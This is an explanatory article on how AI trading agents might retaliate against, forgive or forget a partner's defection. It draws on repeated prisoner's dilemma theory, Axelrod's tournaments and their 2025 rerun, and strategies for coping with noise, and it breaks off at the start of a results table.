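# Retaliation, forgiveness and forgetting in AI agents

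## The problem: what an agent should do after it has been wronged

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, for example by ordering stock, negotiating a price or submitting code. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, one will sooner or later fail to keep its side of a bargain, and the other needs a rule for what to do next. Game theorists have studied such rules since about 1950, mostly with very small games, and people who design AI agents still use the same games.

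Suppose two purchasing agents, one for a bakery and one for a brewery, swap surplus stock every Monday. The bakery's agent sends sugar, the brewery's agent sends yeast, and each shipment leaves before the other arrives. One Monday the yeast doesn't come. Maybe the van broke down, or maybe the brewery's agent found a better price elsewhere and said nothing. Either way, the bakery's agent has to decide what to do about next Monday's sugar shipment.

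The wronged agent can retaliate, which means making its partner worse off because of what the partner did, for instance by keeping the sugar. It can forgive, which means keeping the missing yeast on record but sending the sugar anyway. It can forget, if its designer has set it up to delete old records, read only the last few weeks, or give old events less weight. Or it can leave and buy its yeast from someone else.

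These are separate choices, and an agent can be harsh on one and mild on another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which tests forgiveness in language models, has separate scenarios for punishing a partner, choosing between partners, and playing on after a partner has defected. In one, a partner has taken $15 more than its share of a common pool, and the model may pay $5 to make that partner lose $15. This is costly punishment, which is more drastic than holding back sugar because holding back sugar saves the bakery money. In another, the model picks a partner for its next game from two candidates, one that returned a fair share in eight of its last ten games and one that did so in two. An agent could sensibly refuse to spend the $5 and still choose the fairer partner.

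Forgiving and forgetting are easier to confuse, because on any given Monday both kinds of agent ship the sugar. The difference appears when the yeast goes missing for the third time, since only the forgiving agent can tell that it is the third. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares language-model agents that see the last 2 rounds with agents that see the last 80, labels the former "forgivers", and describes short recall as a "functional forgiveness mechanism". "Forgetting" is the better word, because an agent can't pardon an old offence that is no longer in its history.

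An agent can also forget gradually. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiation among language models. Each agent keeps a trust score and multiplies its accumulated evidence by 0.9 after every episode, so evidence from ten episodes ago has about 35% of its original weight. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the logged evidence, they detected 91.0% of adversaries with this setting, 89.8% with no forgetting, and 86.5% with a factor of 0.5. The differences are small, and the researchers did not run new negotiations at the other settings, but the results suggest that a little forgetting need not make an agent gullible.

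### The prisoner's dilemma

The two purchasing agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can cooperate, by bearing the cost of shipping goods that help the other side, or defect, by keeping the goods and taking the private gain. In the table, the bakery's payoff comes first and the units are arbitrary.

| | Brewery ships | Brewery keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

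Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0).

If the brewery sends its yeast, the bakery earns 5 by keeping its sugar and 3 by sending it. If the brewery keeps its yeast, the bakery earns 1 by keeping and 0 by sending. The bakery earns more by keeping in both cases, and so does the brewery, so two agents that reason this way end up with 1 each instead of 3. The numbers also satisfy 2R > T + S (6 against 5), so partners can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

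That conclusion holds if the game is played only once. If it is repeated, each side can make next week's shipment depend on this week's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces this point to early 1950, almost the start of the subject, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash commented that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and he described a strategy of permanent retaliation that would keep both sides cooperating if neither knew when the rounds would end.

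The standard model leaves the end of the interaction open because a known end can undermine cooperation. Suppose both agents know that their contract expires after week 52. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in week 52, so both will defect then. Nothing they do in week 51 can change that, so they will defect in week 51 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. The argument requires both agents to be fully rational and to know that about each other, which is often not true of real people and software.

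### When a threat deters

The continuation probability, δ (delta), is the chance after each round that the same two agents will meet for another. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. A payoff due in the next round arrives only with probability δ, and one due the round after that with probability δ², so the agents should discount the payoffs by those factors.

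Grim trigger, the strategy that Nash described, is to cooperate until the partner defects once and then to defect for ever. If the bakery's agent plays it, a brewery agent that always ships can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If the brewery's agent keeps the yeast, it gets T this week. The bakery will never ship again, so the best that the brewery's agent can get afterwards is P a week, and its total is

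T + δP/(1 − δ).

Honest shipping is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

An even chance of another week is enough.

Tit-for-tat is gentler. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and it is famous because it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the 1980s, and won again when Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran the second of them for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Against a partner that defects for good, tit-for-tat does exactly what grim trigger does, and the threshold is again 1/2. But it offers a cheat a cheaper way out. The brewery's agent can keep the yeast this week, ship next week while the bakery takes its revenge, and then carry on as though nothing had happened. It collects T, then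 S, then R for ever. From the third week on this matches honest play, so only two weeks need comparing:

R + δR ≥ T + δS, which gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

At δ = 0.6, which lies between the two thresholds, always shipping is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5. Against grim trigger, defecting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 1/0.4 = 6.5, so the brewery's agent ships. Against tit-for-tat, defecting once and then shipping again is worth 5 + 0 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.7, so the agent cheats. Cheating every other week is worth slightly more, about 7.8.

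A milder punishment therefore needs a longer expected relationship to deter cheating: at least three rounds on average for tit-for-tat, compared with two for grim trigger. The same is true if the bakery's agent suspends trade for a fixed time. In each week that both agents withhold, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3. It loses 2, the same amount it gained by cheating, so a one-week suspension deters only if another week is certain. A two-week suspension deters if δ is at least about 0.62, and the requirement falls towards grim trigger's 1/2 as the suspension gets longer. An agent that always forgives deters nobody at any δ, because its partner can take 5 every week.

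### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

All of these sums assume that the bakery's agent will retaliate, but retaliating may not be in its interest. Suppose that both agents play tit-for-tat and the brewery's agent defects once. If the bakery's agent retaliates, the brewery's agent copies that defection the following week, and the two keep taking turns defecting. The bakery then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which at δ = 0.9 is worth about 26.3, whereas letting the matter drop is worth 30. Game theorists say that tit-for-tat is in general not "subgame perfect", meaning that after some histories a player would gain by abandoning it.

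Grim trigger passes that test, because if each agent expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by shipping alone. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) describes a different weakness. Under permanent defection, the victim loses 2 a week, and so does the cheat. If the two can talk, the cheat can propose that they overlook the incident and go back to earning 3 each, and both would be better off agreeing. If the cheat expects the victim to forgive it in this way, the threat does little to deter it. This problem matters for language-model agents, which can send each other messages, but much less for a simple program whose developer has written the punishment into fixed code.

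Farrell and Maskin look for punishments that the victim has no reason to waive. A simple one in the prisoner's dilemma is for the cheat to cooperate for a set number of rounds while the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. In our example, the brewery sends yeast and gets no sugar. The bakery's agent earns 5 during this penance instead of its usual 3, so it won't agree to cut it short. If the brewery's agent stops cooperating during the penance, the penance starts again. With these payoffs, one week is enough if δ is at least 2/3, by the same arithmetic as for tit-for-tat.

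### What repetition can and cannot guarantee

The general result behind this is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical version and then stronger ones. If players care enough about the future, any pattern of play can be stable as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Nobody gains by departing from the pattern alone, because the others would respond by holding the offender to that minimum. In the table above, the minimum is 1, which an agent can always secure by never shipping.

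The theorem therefore allows steady cooperation, since 3 each is above the floor, but it also allows many other outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that mutual cooperation in this game can make up any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, in some equilibrium. The agents are in equilibrium if neither ever ships anything, and also if the bakery ships every week and the brewery ships two weeks in three. In the second case the bakery averages 2 and the brewery about 3.7, and if the brewery's agent threatens to end all trade at the first protest, a patient bakery agent does best to accept the arrangement. An agent's ability to retaliate can thus sustain an extortionate bargain as well as a fair one, and the theorem does not predict which outcome two particular agents will reach.

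### Questions to ask of each case

Real cases are messier than two agents and a table of payoffs. Whether retaliation helps in a given one depends largely on five things.

- Who punishes? In the sums above it is always the victim. It could also be other traders, or whoever runs the marketplace, but then they need a reason to bother. For games with more than two players, Fudenberg and Maskin build in rewards for players who have carried out a punishment.

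- What does punishing cost the punisher? Tit-for-tat's single week of revenge earns the bakery 5 if the brewery makes amends. Grim trigger costs it 2 a week for ever. If punishing is expensive, a threat to do it is harder to believe.

- How reliably can the agent observe wrongdoing? *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) works out when an agent should put a defection down to accident, assuming that a hostile partner defects on nearly every move. For a single incident, the agent should do so only if it was already more sure of its partner's good intentions than one minus the accident rate. If one delivery in twenty goes astray by chance, that means more than 95% sure. The rarer accidents are, the more prior trust it takes to excuse one.

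- How does the punishment end? It may stop after a fixed time, after amends, when the record fades, or never. A curriculum page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative Agents*, describes a "Grudger" agent as "initially nice, but vengeful and wholly unforgiving". For such an agent one broken-down van is the end of the relationship, however good the brewery's intentions were.

- Who else does it affect? The bakery's customers go without bread while the two agents feud. Outsiders can also lose when retaliation works: if two sellers keep prices high by threatening to punish any price cut, their buyers pay for that cooperation. The owners of the agents may not mind. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that most people, given the choice, would probably pick an assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

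## Axelrod's computer tournaments and their 2025 rerun

Because many arrangements can be stable in a repeated game, theory alone can't determine which rule to give an agent that knows nothing about its partner. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested rules by experiment. He asked game theorists for programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran them against each other. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) offered the results as a "primer" on playing the game well, and many researchers have since used them that way.

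### Two tournaments, one winner

The first tournament had 14 entries. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and an extra program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. Each game lasted exactly 200 moves with the payoffs used above, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that never did would get 200. The highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which won with an average of 504.

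Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, found that a single property, being "nice", separated the high-scoring entries from the low-scoring ones. A nice entry was never the first to defect, at least until the last couple of moves. The top eight entries were all nice and scored between 472 and 504, while the best of the rest scored 401.

One game shows how not being nice could lower a program's score. An entry called Joss copied its partner's last move, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this on move 6. Tit-for-tat defected in response on move 7, Joss copied that on move 8, and the two kept alternating defections. On move 25 Joss made another unprovoked defection, which started a second alternating series that filled the gaps in the first. From then on, both programs defected on every move. Joss finished with 241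 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the tournament. He had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, but nobody entered it.

For the second tournament he gave every entrant a detailed analysis of the first. He got 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and RANDOM brought the field to 63. He also hid the length of the games, announcing only a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. That is a continuation probability of 0.99654, or 289 rounds on average, far above any of the thresholds for deterrence worked out earlier. (In practice he drew five lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used the same five for every pair.)

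Tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-two-tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith had entered this time, came 24th. Some entrants had read the advice to be forgiving and wrote programs to exploit anyone who followed it. One of these, Tester, defects on the first move. If the partner ever defects, Tester apologizes by cooperating and plays tit-for-tat from then on. If the partner doesn't retaliate, Tester is soon defecting on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats never meets two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a move to Tester's 4. Tit-for-tat retaliates on move 2, so Tester starts cooperating, and tit-for-tat ends up one point short of the score for full cooperation. Tester gained little overall and came 46th, because it provoked too many other programs.

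Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to five properties. It is nice, provocable (it retaliates promptly), forgiving (it returns to cooperation when its partner does), non-envious (it doesn't try to outscore its partner) and simple enough for others to work out. The lack of envy is quite literal: tit-for-tat cannot score more than its partner in any game. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, ranked the first tournament by games won instead of points, and tit-for-tat came last with none. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted the program.)

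### Running it 25,000 times

For a long time nobody could check these results. When Vincent Knight asked Axelrod in 2015 whether any of the code still existed, Axelrod replied that he didn't have the code for the first round but that the second round's was online. That code includes the submitted strategies, written in Fortran, but the final program that ran the tournament has not survived. Knight and colleagues got the old code to compile, corrected a bug in one entry, and connected the strategies to a modern tournament program. Because some entries choose at random, the result varies from run to run. Axelrod had only one set of five games per pair, whereas the rerun repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times.

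Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry, which has the file name k42r and had come third in 1980, won about 31%. Their average scores were very close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points a move. With a bit of luck, Borufsen's more complicated program would have won the original tournament, and it might have received the praise that tit-for-tat got over the next forty years.

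The rest of the ranking mostly held up. The one large exception was Champion, an entry named after its author, which fell from second place to twelfth. Its code had the bug, a counter that could carry over from one game into the next, and the researchers can't tell whether the bug affected the original result.

### How k42r ends a feud

k42r plays tit-for-tat with three additions. The exact rules are in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of the open-source library that Knight and his co-authors used for the rerun.

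- If both sides have defected three times in a row, k42r cooperates once.
- If the two sides have been taking turns defecting for several rounds, it replaces its next defection with a cooperation.
- In round 27, and every 25 rounds after that, it counts how often the partner has cooperated since the last count. If the answer is fewer than three times, it treats the partner as hopeless. If the answer is between 8 and 17, and less than 70% of those cooperations followed a cooperation of its own, it treats the partner as random. In both cases it defects on every move until the next count.

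The first two rules depend on each other. Suppose k42r and a tit-for-tat partner are both defecting, a state that two tit-for-tat players would never leave. After three rounds of this, k42r cooperates while the partner still defects. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so they start taking turns defecting. A few rounds later k42r skips one retaliation, and both cooperate from then on. It takes five rounds to get from k42r's first conciliatory move to steady cooperation.

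Giving up on hopeless partners limits the points k42r loses this way. Against a program that always defects, k42r offers cooperation six times before round 27, losing one point each time, and makes no offers after that. The counts go back to zero each time, so k42r could in principle resume cooperating with a partner. But the partner would have to cooperate several times while k42r was defecting on every move, and a partner that only reciprocates won't do that.

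### A field that suited tit-for-tat

Entrants to the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first. Many wrote programs that resembled it or that cooperated with programs like it, so the field was very cooperative. In the rerun, the average entry cooperated 75% of the time, and only the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. A program that answers cooperation with cooperation will do well against such opponents.

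Knight and colleagues tested how much the outcome depended on the other entrants by adding strategies that Axelrod never received. They tried every possible set of one, two, three or four strategies from a pool of 209, for a total of almost 79 million tournaments. With one added strategy, tit-for-tat won 177 of the 209 tournaments and k42r won 31. With two, three and four added strategies, tit-for-tat won 72%, 61% and 75% of the tournaments.

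Knight and colleagues take this result as a sign that Axelrod's field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, not as proof that tit-for-tat is a strong strategy, and they call generalising from that tournament "a mistake". Their reading seems right, because four newcomers in a field of 67 have little effect on anyone's average. Tit-for-tat was still earning nearly all its points against the programs that were in the field when it won before.

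In the first, smaller tournament, a single entry could decide the result. An entry called Downing estimated how its partner responded to defection, then chose whatever seemed likely to score highest. Its initial estimate was that partners don't respond at all, so it opened every game with two defections. Tit-for-tat's prompt replies led Downing to cooperate, and tit-for-tat scored 597 points in that game. The entry that finished third overall scored only 158 against Downing. If Downing is removed from the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, the third-placed entry wins the tournament with 509 points a game to tit-for-tat's 498.

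Axelrod called Downing a "kingmaker" and warned that no strategy is best regardless of what the others do. He also recalculated the second tournament with six very different mixes of program types, and tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the format instead. They split the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these competitions, while the original runner-up won 30%. This is weak evidence against tit-for-tat, because the finalists were nearly always nice programs, which cooperate with each other until almost the last move, so a point or two out of 600 could decide a final. The results mostly show that the ranking among the nice programs means little.

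All of these tournaments also used the same four payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would lose if being betrayed once lost a player far more points than a round of cooperation earns, and they cite a series of simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### 272 strategies

Knight and colleagues then put the 63 original entries and all 209 newcomers into one tournament, with no errors in the moves. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th, ahead of tit-for-tat. It also finished ahead of tit-for-tat when moves occasionally went wrong.

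Researchers had trained eleven of the top 15 strategies, rather than designing them by hand, using algorithms that try many variants and keep the ones that score well. The winner is a lookup table, which lists a move for each pattern of earlier moves. It averaged 2.802 points a move, compared with 2.735 for k42r, and cooperated 76% of the time, compared with a field average of 63%. The leaders cooperate with each other but much less with low-ranking opponents, and they appear to owe part of their success to exploiting the low-ranking ones.

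Tit-for-tat benefited from the mix of opponents it faced in 1980, and the trained strategies do here too. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) point out in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that these strategies were trained against the same library that makes up most of the field. The trained strategies' lead is good evidence that training against known opponents works, but much weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar ones.

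The leaders don't all follow Axelrod's advice. Knight and colleagues find a better match in five later guidelines, which three of them had drawn from a large study of tournaments:

- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if moves don't go wrong or the games are long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, retaliating readily in short matches and being generous where there are errors.
- Don't be afraid to be clever.
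- Adapt to the field, by cooperating about as much as the average entrant.

The first and fourth contradict Axelrod outright. Niceness and reciprocity survive, with conditions attached.

In an early version of the study behind this list, Glynatsi and Knight ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In ordinary tournaments of fixed length, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings. The winners of those tournaments almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and defected after mutual defection.

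When games ended at random, the winners cooperated less than 10% of the time. The researchers had drawn the chance of ending from the whole range between 0 and 1, so in about half of these tournaments the chance of continuing was below 1/2, too low for even grim trigger to deter a defection at these payoffs. Where the chance of ending was below 0.1, trained strategies led again, and grim trigger came ninth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In Axelrod's first tournament, grim trigger had been next to last among the eight nice entries. So even the value of forgiveness depends on which other strategies are competing. If no move goes wrong, every defection is deliberate, and refusing to forgive hurts a player only when the partner would have returned to cooperating.

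### From a winning entry to a good rule for agents

A designer who wants to copy a tournament winner needs to know whether the agent will meet partners like the winner's opponents. If most of the other agents in a market reciprocate, the second tournament is a fair model of that market, and tit-for-tat or k42r is a sensible choice. If many of them are naive, a program built to win will exploit them, and whether that counts as success depends on whose interests the designer serves.

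A tournament ranks programs by their own scores, so an exploiter is credited with the 2 points a round it gains over mutual cooperation but not charged for the 3 its victim loses. Glynatsi and Knight recall an extreme case from an anniversary tournament in 2004, when a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise each other and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places. If a helper cooperates while the favoured program defects, the pair earns one point a round less in total than if both had cooperated.

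A company that installs the same rule in all its agents can also look at how the rule scores against its own copy. In the first tournament, each of the top eight programs scored close to 600 in that game, while Downing scored 202, barely better than permanent defection. A company can use this score to reject bad rules, but not to choose among good ones. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates all score 600 against themselves and differ only in how they treat other programs.

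The mix of agents can also change as owners drop rules that do badly. Axelrod simulated this with the entries from his second tournament, making each program's share of the population grow or shrink with its score. Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that wasn't nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Then the weaker programs ran out, and by generation 1,000 Harrington was extinct, while tit-for-tat was the most common program and still growing. The trained strategies might last longer than Harrington because they cooperate with each other, but a high score in a field full of weak opponents doesn't guarantee that.

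## Repeated games in which moves go wrong

No program in Axelrod's tournaments defected by accident. Some, such as Joss, defected at random, but they were written to do so. In real trade, vans break down, messages get lost and agents misread invoices. Game theorists call this noise and model it as a small chance ε (epsilon) that a move turns out to be the opposite of what the player intended, or looks that way to the partner. Even a very small ε can change which rules do well.

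### One missed delivery

Suppose that both purchasing agents play tit-for-tat and that the yeast van breaks down in week 3.

| Week | Bakery | Brewery | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ships | ships | 3, 3 |
| 3 | ships | keeps (by accident) | 0, 5 |
| 4 | keeps | ships | 5, 0 |
| 5 | ships | keeps | 0, 5 |
| 6 | keeps | ships | 5, 0 |

From week 4 on, the two agents take turns retaliating, as in the earlier examples. Each averages 2.5 a week instead of 3, and nothing in either program will end the cycle.

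Only another accident can end the feud, and it may make matters worse. Each week of the feud, one agent is due to ship and the other to keep. If the agent due to keep ships by mistake, both have shipped and cooperation resumes. If the shipment goes astray, both have kept, and they will keep every week, earning 1 each, until something else goes wrong.

To find the long-run average, follow one move backwards. The bakery's move this week is a copy of the brewery's move last week, which was a copy of the bakery's move the week before, and so on back to week 1. Each step has a chance ε of going wrong. Both agents set out to cooperate, so the bakery ships in week n if the number of errors along this chain is even, which has probability

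½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term vanishes and leaves ½. The same is true of the brewery. The brewery's move this week comes from a separate chain, which shares no errors with the bakery's, so the two moves are independent. Each of the four outcomes therefore comes up a quarter of the time, and each agent averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both agents tossed a coin every week.

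The error rate doesn't affect that figure, only how quickly the agents reach it. At ε = 0.01, the chance that a given agent ships falls to about 75% by week 34, and at ε = 0.001 the same decline takes about 350 weeks. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". This result applies to long relationships, and two agents can ignore it if they expect to trade for ten weeks and one van in a thousand breaks down.

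### How much generosity an agent can afford

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability q after its partner defects. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) credits the idea to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. A higher q ends feuds sooner but lets more cheating go unpunished, so a designer wants the highest q that still deters cheating. If the relationship is long (δ close to 1) and errors are rare, two ways of cheating determine that limit.

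The brewery's agent could keep the yeast once and then go back to shipping. It gains T − R = 2 that week. The next week the bakery's agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the brewery R − S = 3. Cheating once doesn't pay if

(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, which gives q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Or the brewery's agent could keep the yeast every week. It then gets T whenever the bakery's agent is generous and P otherwise. This doesn't pay if

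qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, which gives q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Both conditions have to hold, so the limit is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

The bakery's agent can thus let one defection in three go unanswered. A constant defector then earns 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about 2.33 a week, well below the 3 it could get by shipping. An agent that cheats only once exactly breaks even, so in practice q should be a little under 1/3. It should be lower still if the relationship may end soon, because the chance to retaliate then comes only with probability δ. The first condition becomes q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). This limit is 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, the point at which even plain tit-for-tat stops deterring defection.

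After an accident, the bakery's agent retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, the brewery's agent retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliatory defections is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2, though a third of the time there are none. At ε = 0.01, two generous agents ship about 97% of the time and average about 2.97 a week in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat agents.

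Generosity lowers an agent's payoff most where defectors are common. Against a constant defector, a generous agent ships for nothing every third week and averages 0.67 a week, while tit-for-tat ships for nothing only in the first week and gets 1 each week after that. Boerlijst and colleagues say that generous tit-for-tat therefore needs a "catalyser" before it can spread among defectors, a role that tit-for-tat can play.

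Generosity can also fail when everyone is generous. Boyd and Mathew (2021) point out that programs that always cooperate can spread in such a population. Once these are common, programs that defect can exploit them and spread.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Under generous tit-for-tat, the victim has to end the feud, whereas under contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, the offender ends it. Boerlijst and colleagues describe contrite tit-for-tat in terms of each player's "standing", which starts out good. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner was not. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

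When the yeast van breaks down in week 3, the brewery's agent falls into bad standing. In week 4 the bakery's agent keeps its sugar, which doesn't hurt its own standing, and the brewery's agent ships. Both are now in good standing, and both ship in week 5. Over the two disrupted weeks each side earns 5 instead of 6. An agent following the rule ships nothing to a constant defector after the first week, because the defector never leaves bad standing. Sugden showed that the rule is evolutionarily stable, meaning that if everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different rule can't do better.

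Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, without keeping track of blame. It therefore cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. After the breakdown in week 3, the bakery's agent has earned 0 and switches to keeping, while the brewery's agent has earned 5 and keeps again. Both earn 1 in week 4, so both switch and ship in week 5. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported the strategy's "unexpected success" in simulations of evolving populations.

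Its weakness is that it keeps giving defectors another chance. Against a partner that never ships, it earns 0, switches to keeping, earns 1, and switches back to shipping. The defector gets 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, the same as an honest partner gets. This matches the one-week suspension in the earlier arithmetic, which deters defection only if another week is certain. The rule works better where the payoff for mutual cooperation is higher than the average of T and P.

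Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits partners that never retaliate. If it keeps its goods by accident and the partner ships anyway, it earns 5 and continues to keep its goods until the next accident. Unconditional cooperators therefore do worse against it than against generous tit-for-tat.

The first two columns of the table show each of the four rules playing against a copy of itself. The last column gives a constant defector's long-run average against each rule.

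| Rule | After an accidental defection | After a misread move | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections | Alternating defections | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | Two needless defections on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation, then cooperation | Alternating defections | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | Two bad rounds, then cooperation | 3 |

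A designer must also consider partners that use other rules. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective among players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat does even better among players that have. One likely reason is that a contrite agent corrects only its own mistakes. Suppose the bakery's agent is contrite and the brewery's agent plays plain tit-for-tat. If the sugar goes missing, the bakery's agent accepts one week of retaliation and the dispute ends. If the yeast goes missing, the bakery's agent retaliates, the brewery's agent copies it, and the feud continues as before. A generous agent can end the feud whichever shipment goes missing.

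### When the two sides disagree about what happened

Contrite tit-for-tat fails after a misread move because the two agents disagree about who defected first. Suppose the yeast arrives but the bakery's agent logs it as missing. The bakery's agent therefore keeps its sugar in week 4, as its own records entitle it to do. The brewery's records show a good delivery followed by an unprovoked defection, so its agent keeps the yeast in week 5. The bakery's agent logs that as a second offence. Both agents follow the rule correctly, yet they take turns defecting just as two tit-for-tat players would.

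Boyd and Mathew call this a perception error, as opposed to an execution error, which the offender knows about. Nobody has measured how common perception errors are, but Boyd and Mathew argue that they must be common, because people judge each other's conduct on partial information and tend to judge in their own favour. They also cite a sample of 92 joint ventures, of which only 32 were still running after seven years. That is weaker evidence, because joint ventures end for many other reasons. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation when perception errors are rare, but Boyd and Mathew note that nobody has shown they can do so when such errors are frequent.

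They propose asking a third party to settle disputes. In their model, a player sometimes defects while believing that it has cooperated, and its partner calls an arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds that the player defected, that player falls into bad standing. Otherwise, the partner does. The player in bad standing then cooperates for one round while the other defects, and both return to good standing. A wrong ruling ends the dispute as quickly as a right one, because both players act on the same ruling.

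The arbitrator still has to be right often enough to make complaining worthwhile. Say that a shipment costs the sender c and is worth b to the receiver. If the ruling is correct, the complaining agent may keep its goods for a week, which saves it c. If the ruling is wrong, it has to ship while its partner keeps, which costs it b. When errors are rare, complaining beats letting the matter drop if the arbitrator's accuracy a satisfies

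a × c ≥ (1 − a) × b, or a ≥ b/(b + c).

With b = 3c, that is 75%. When errors are common, deterring deliberate defection becomes the harder requirement. Boyd and Mathew put the accuracy needed for this at about 80%, or about 90% if half of all intended cooperation fails. Accuracy of 50% is never enough. For trading agents, a carrier's tracking record might provide the needed accuracy cheaply, provided both sides have agreed in advance to act on it.

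An arbitrator may not be necessary. Boerlijst and colleagues changed the rules for standing and obtained a strategy called Prudent Pavlov, which they report is evolutionarily stable and immune to both kinds of error.

### Adding errors to Axelrod's field

Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed. Games in that tournament averaged 151 moves, so a game of average length would have about three accidents between the two players. Two copies of tit-for-tat would cooperate on only about 65% of their moves in such a game, by the formula above.

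The average cooperation rate across all entries fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat lost its lead, and several entries from the middle of the rankings moved to the top. Borufsen's k42r, which has rules for ending feuds, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average entry and less than tit-for-tat's 70%. This is only weak evidence against generosity because, as Knight and colleagues say, the entrants were writing for a game without accidents, and many would probably have added some way of correcting errors if they had known moves could go wrong. The rerun shows which of the 1980 entries happened to cope with noise, but not how a rule designed for noise would have done.

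Some of those entries coped very well with noise. In the tournament of 272 strategies, the best-placed original entry came 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5% noise. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more elaborate 1980 programs were too complex for the cooperative field they entered, and that their extra complexity became useful only when moves went wrong.

Generous rules did better in another rerun, which had no noise. Knight and colleagues expanded Axelrod's field for this rerun with the strategies from a smaller tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin published in 2012.

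| Rank | Strategy | Points a move |
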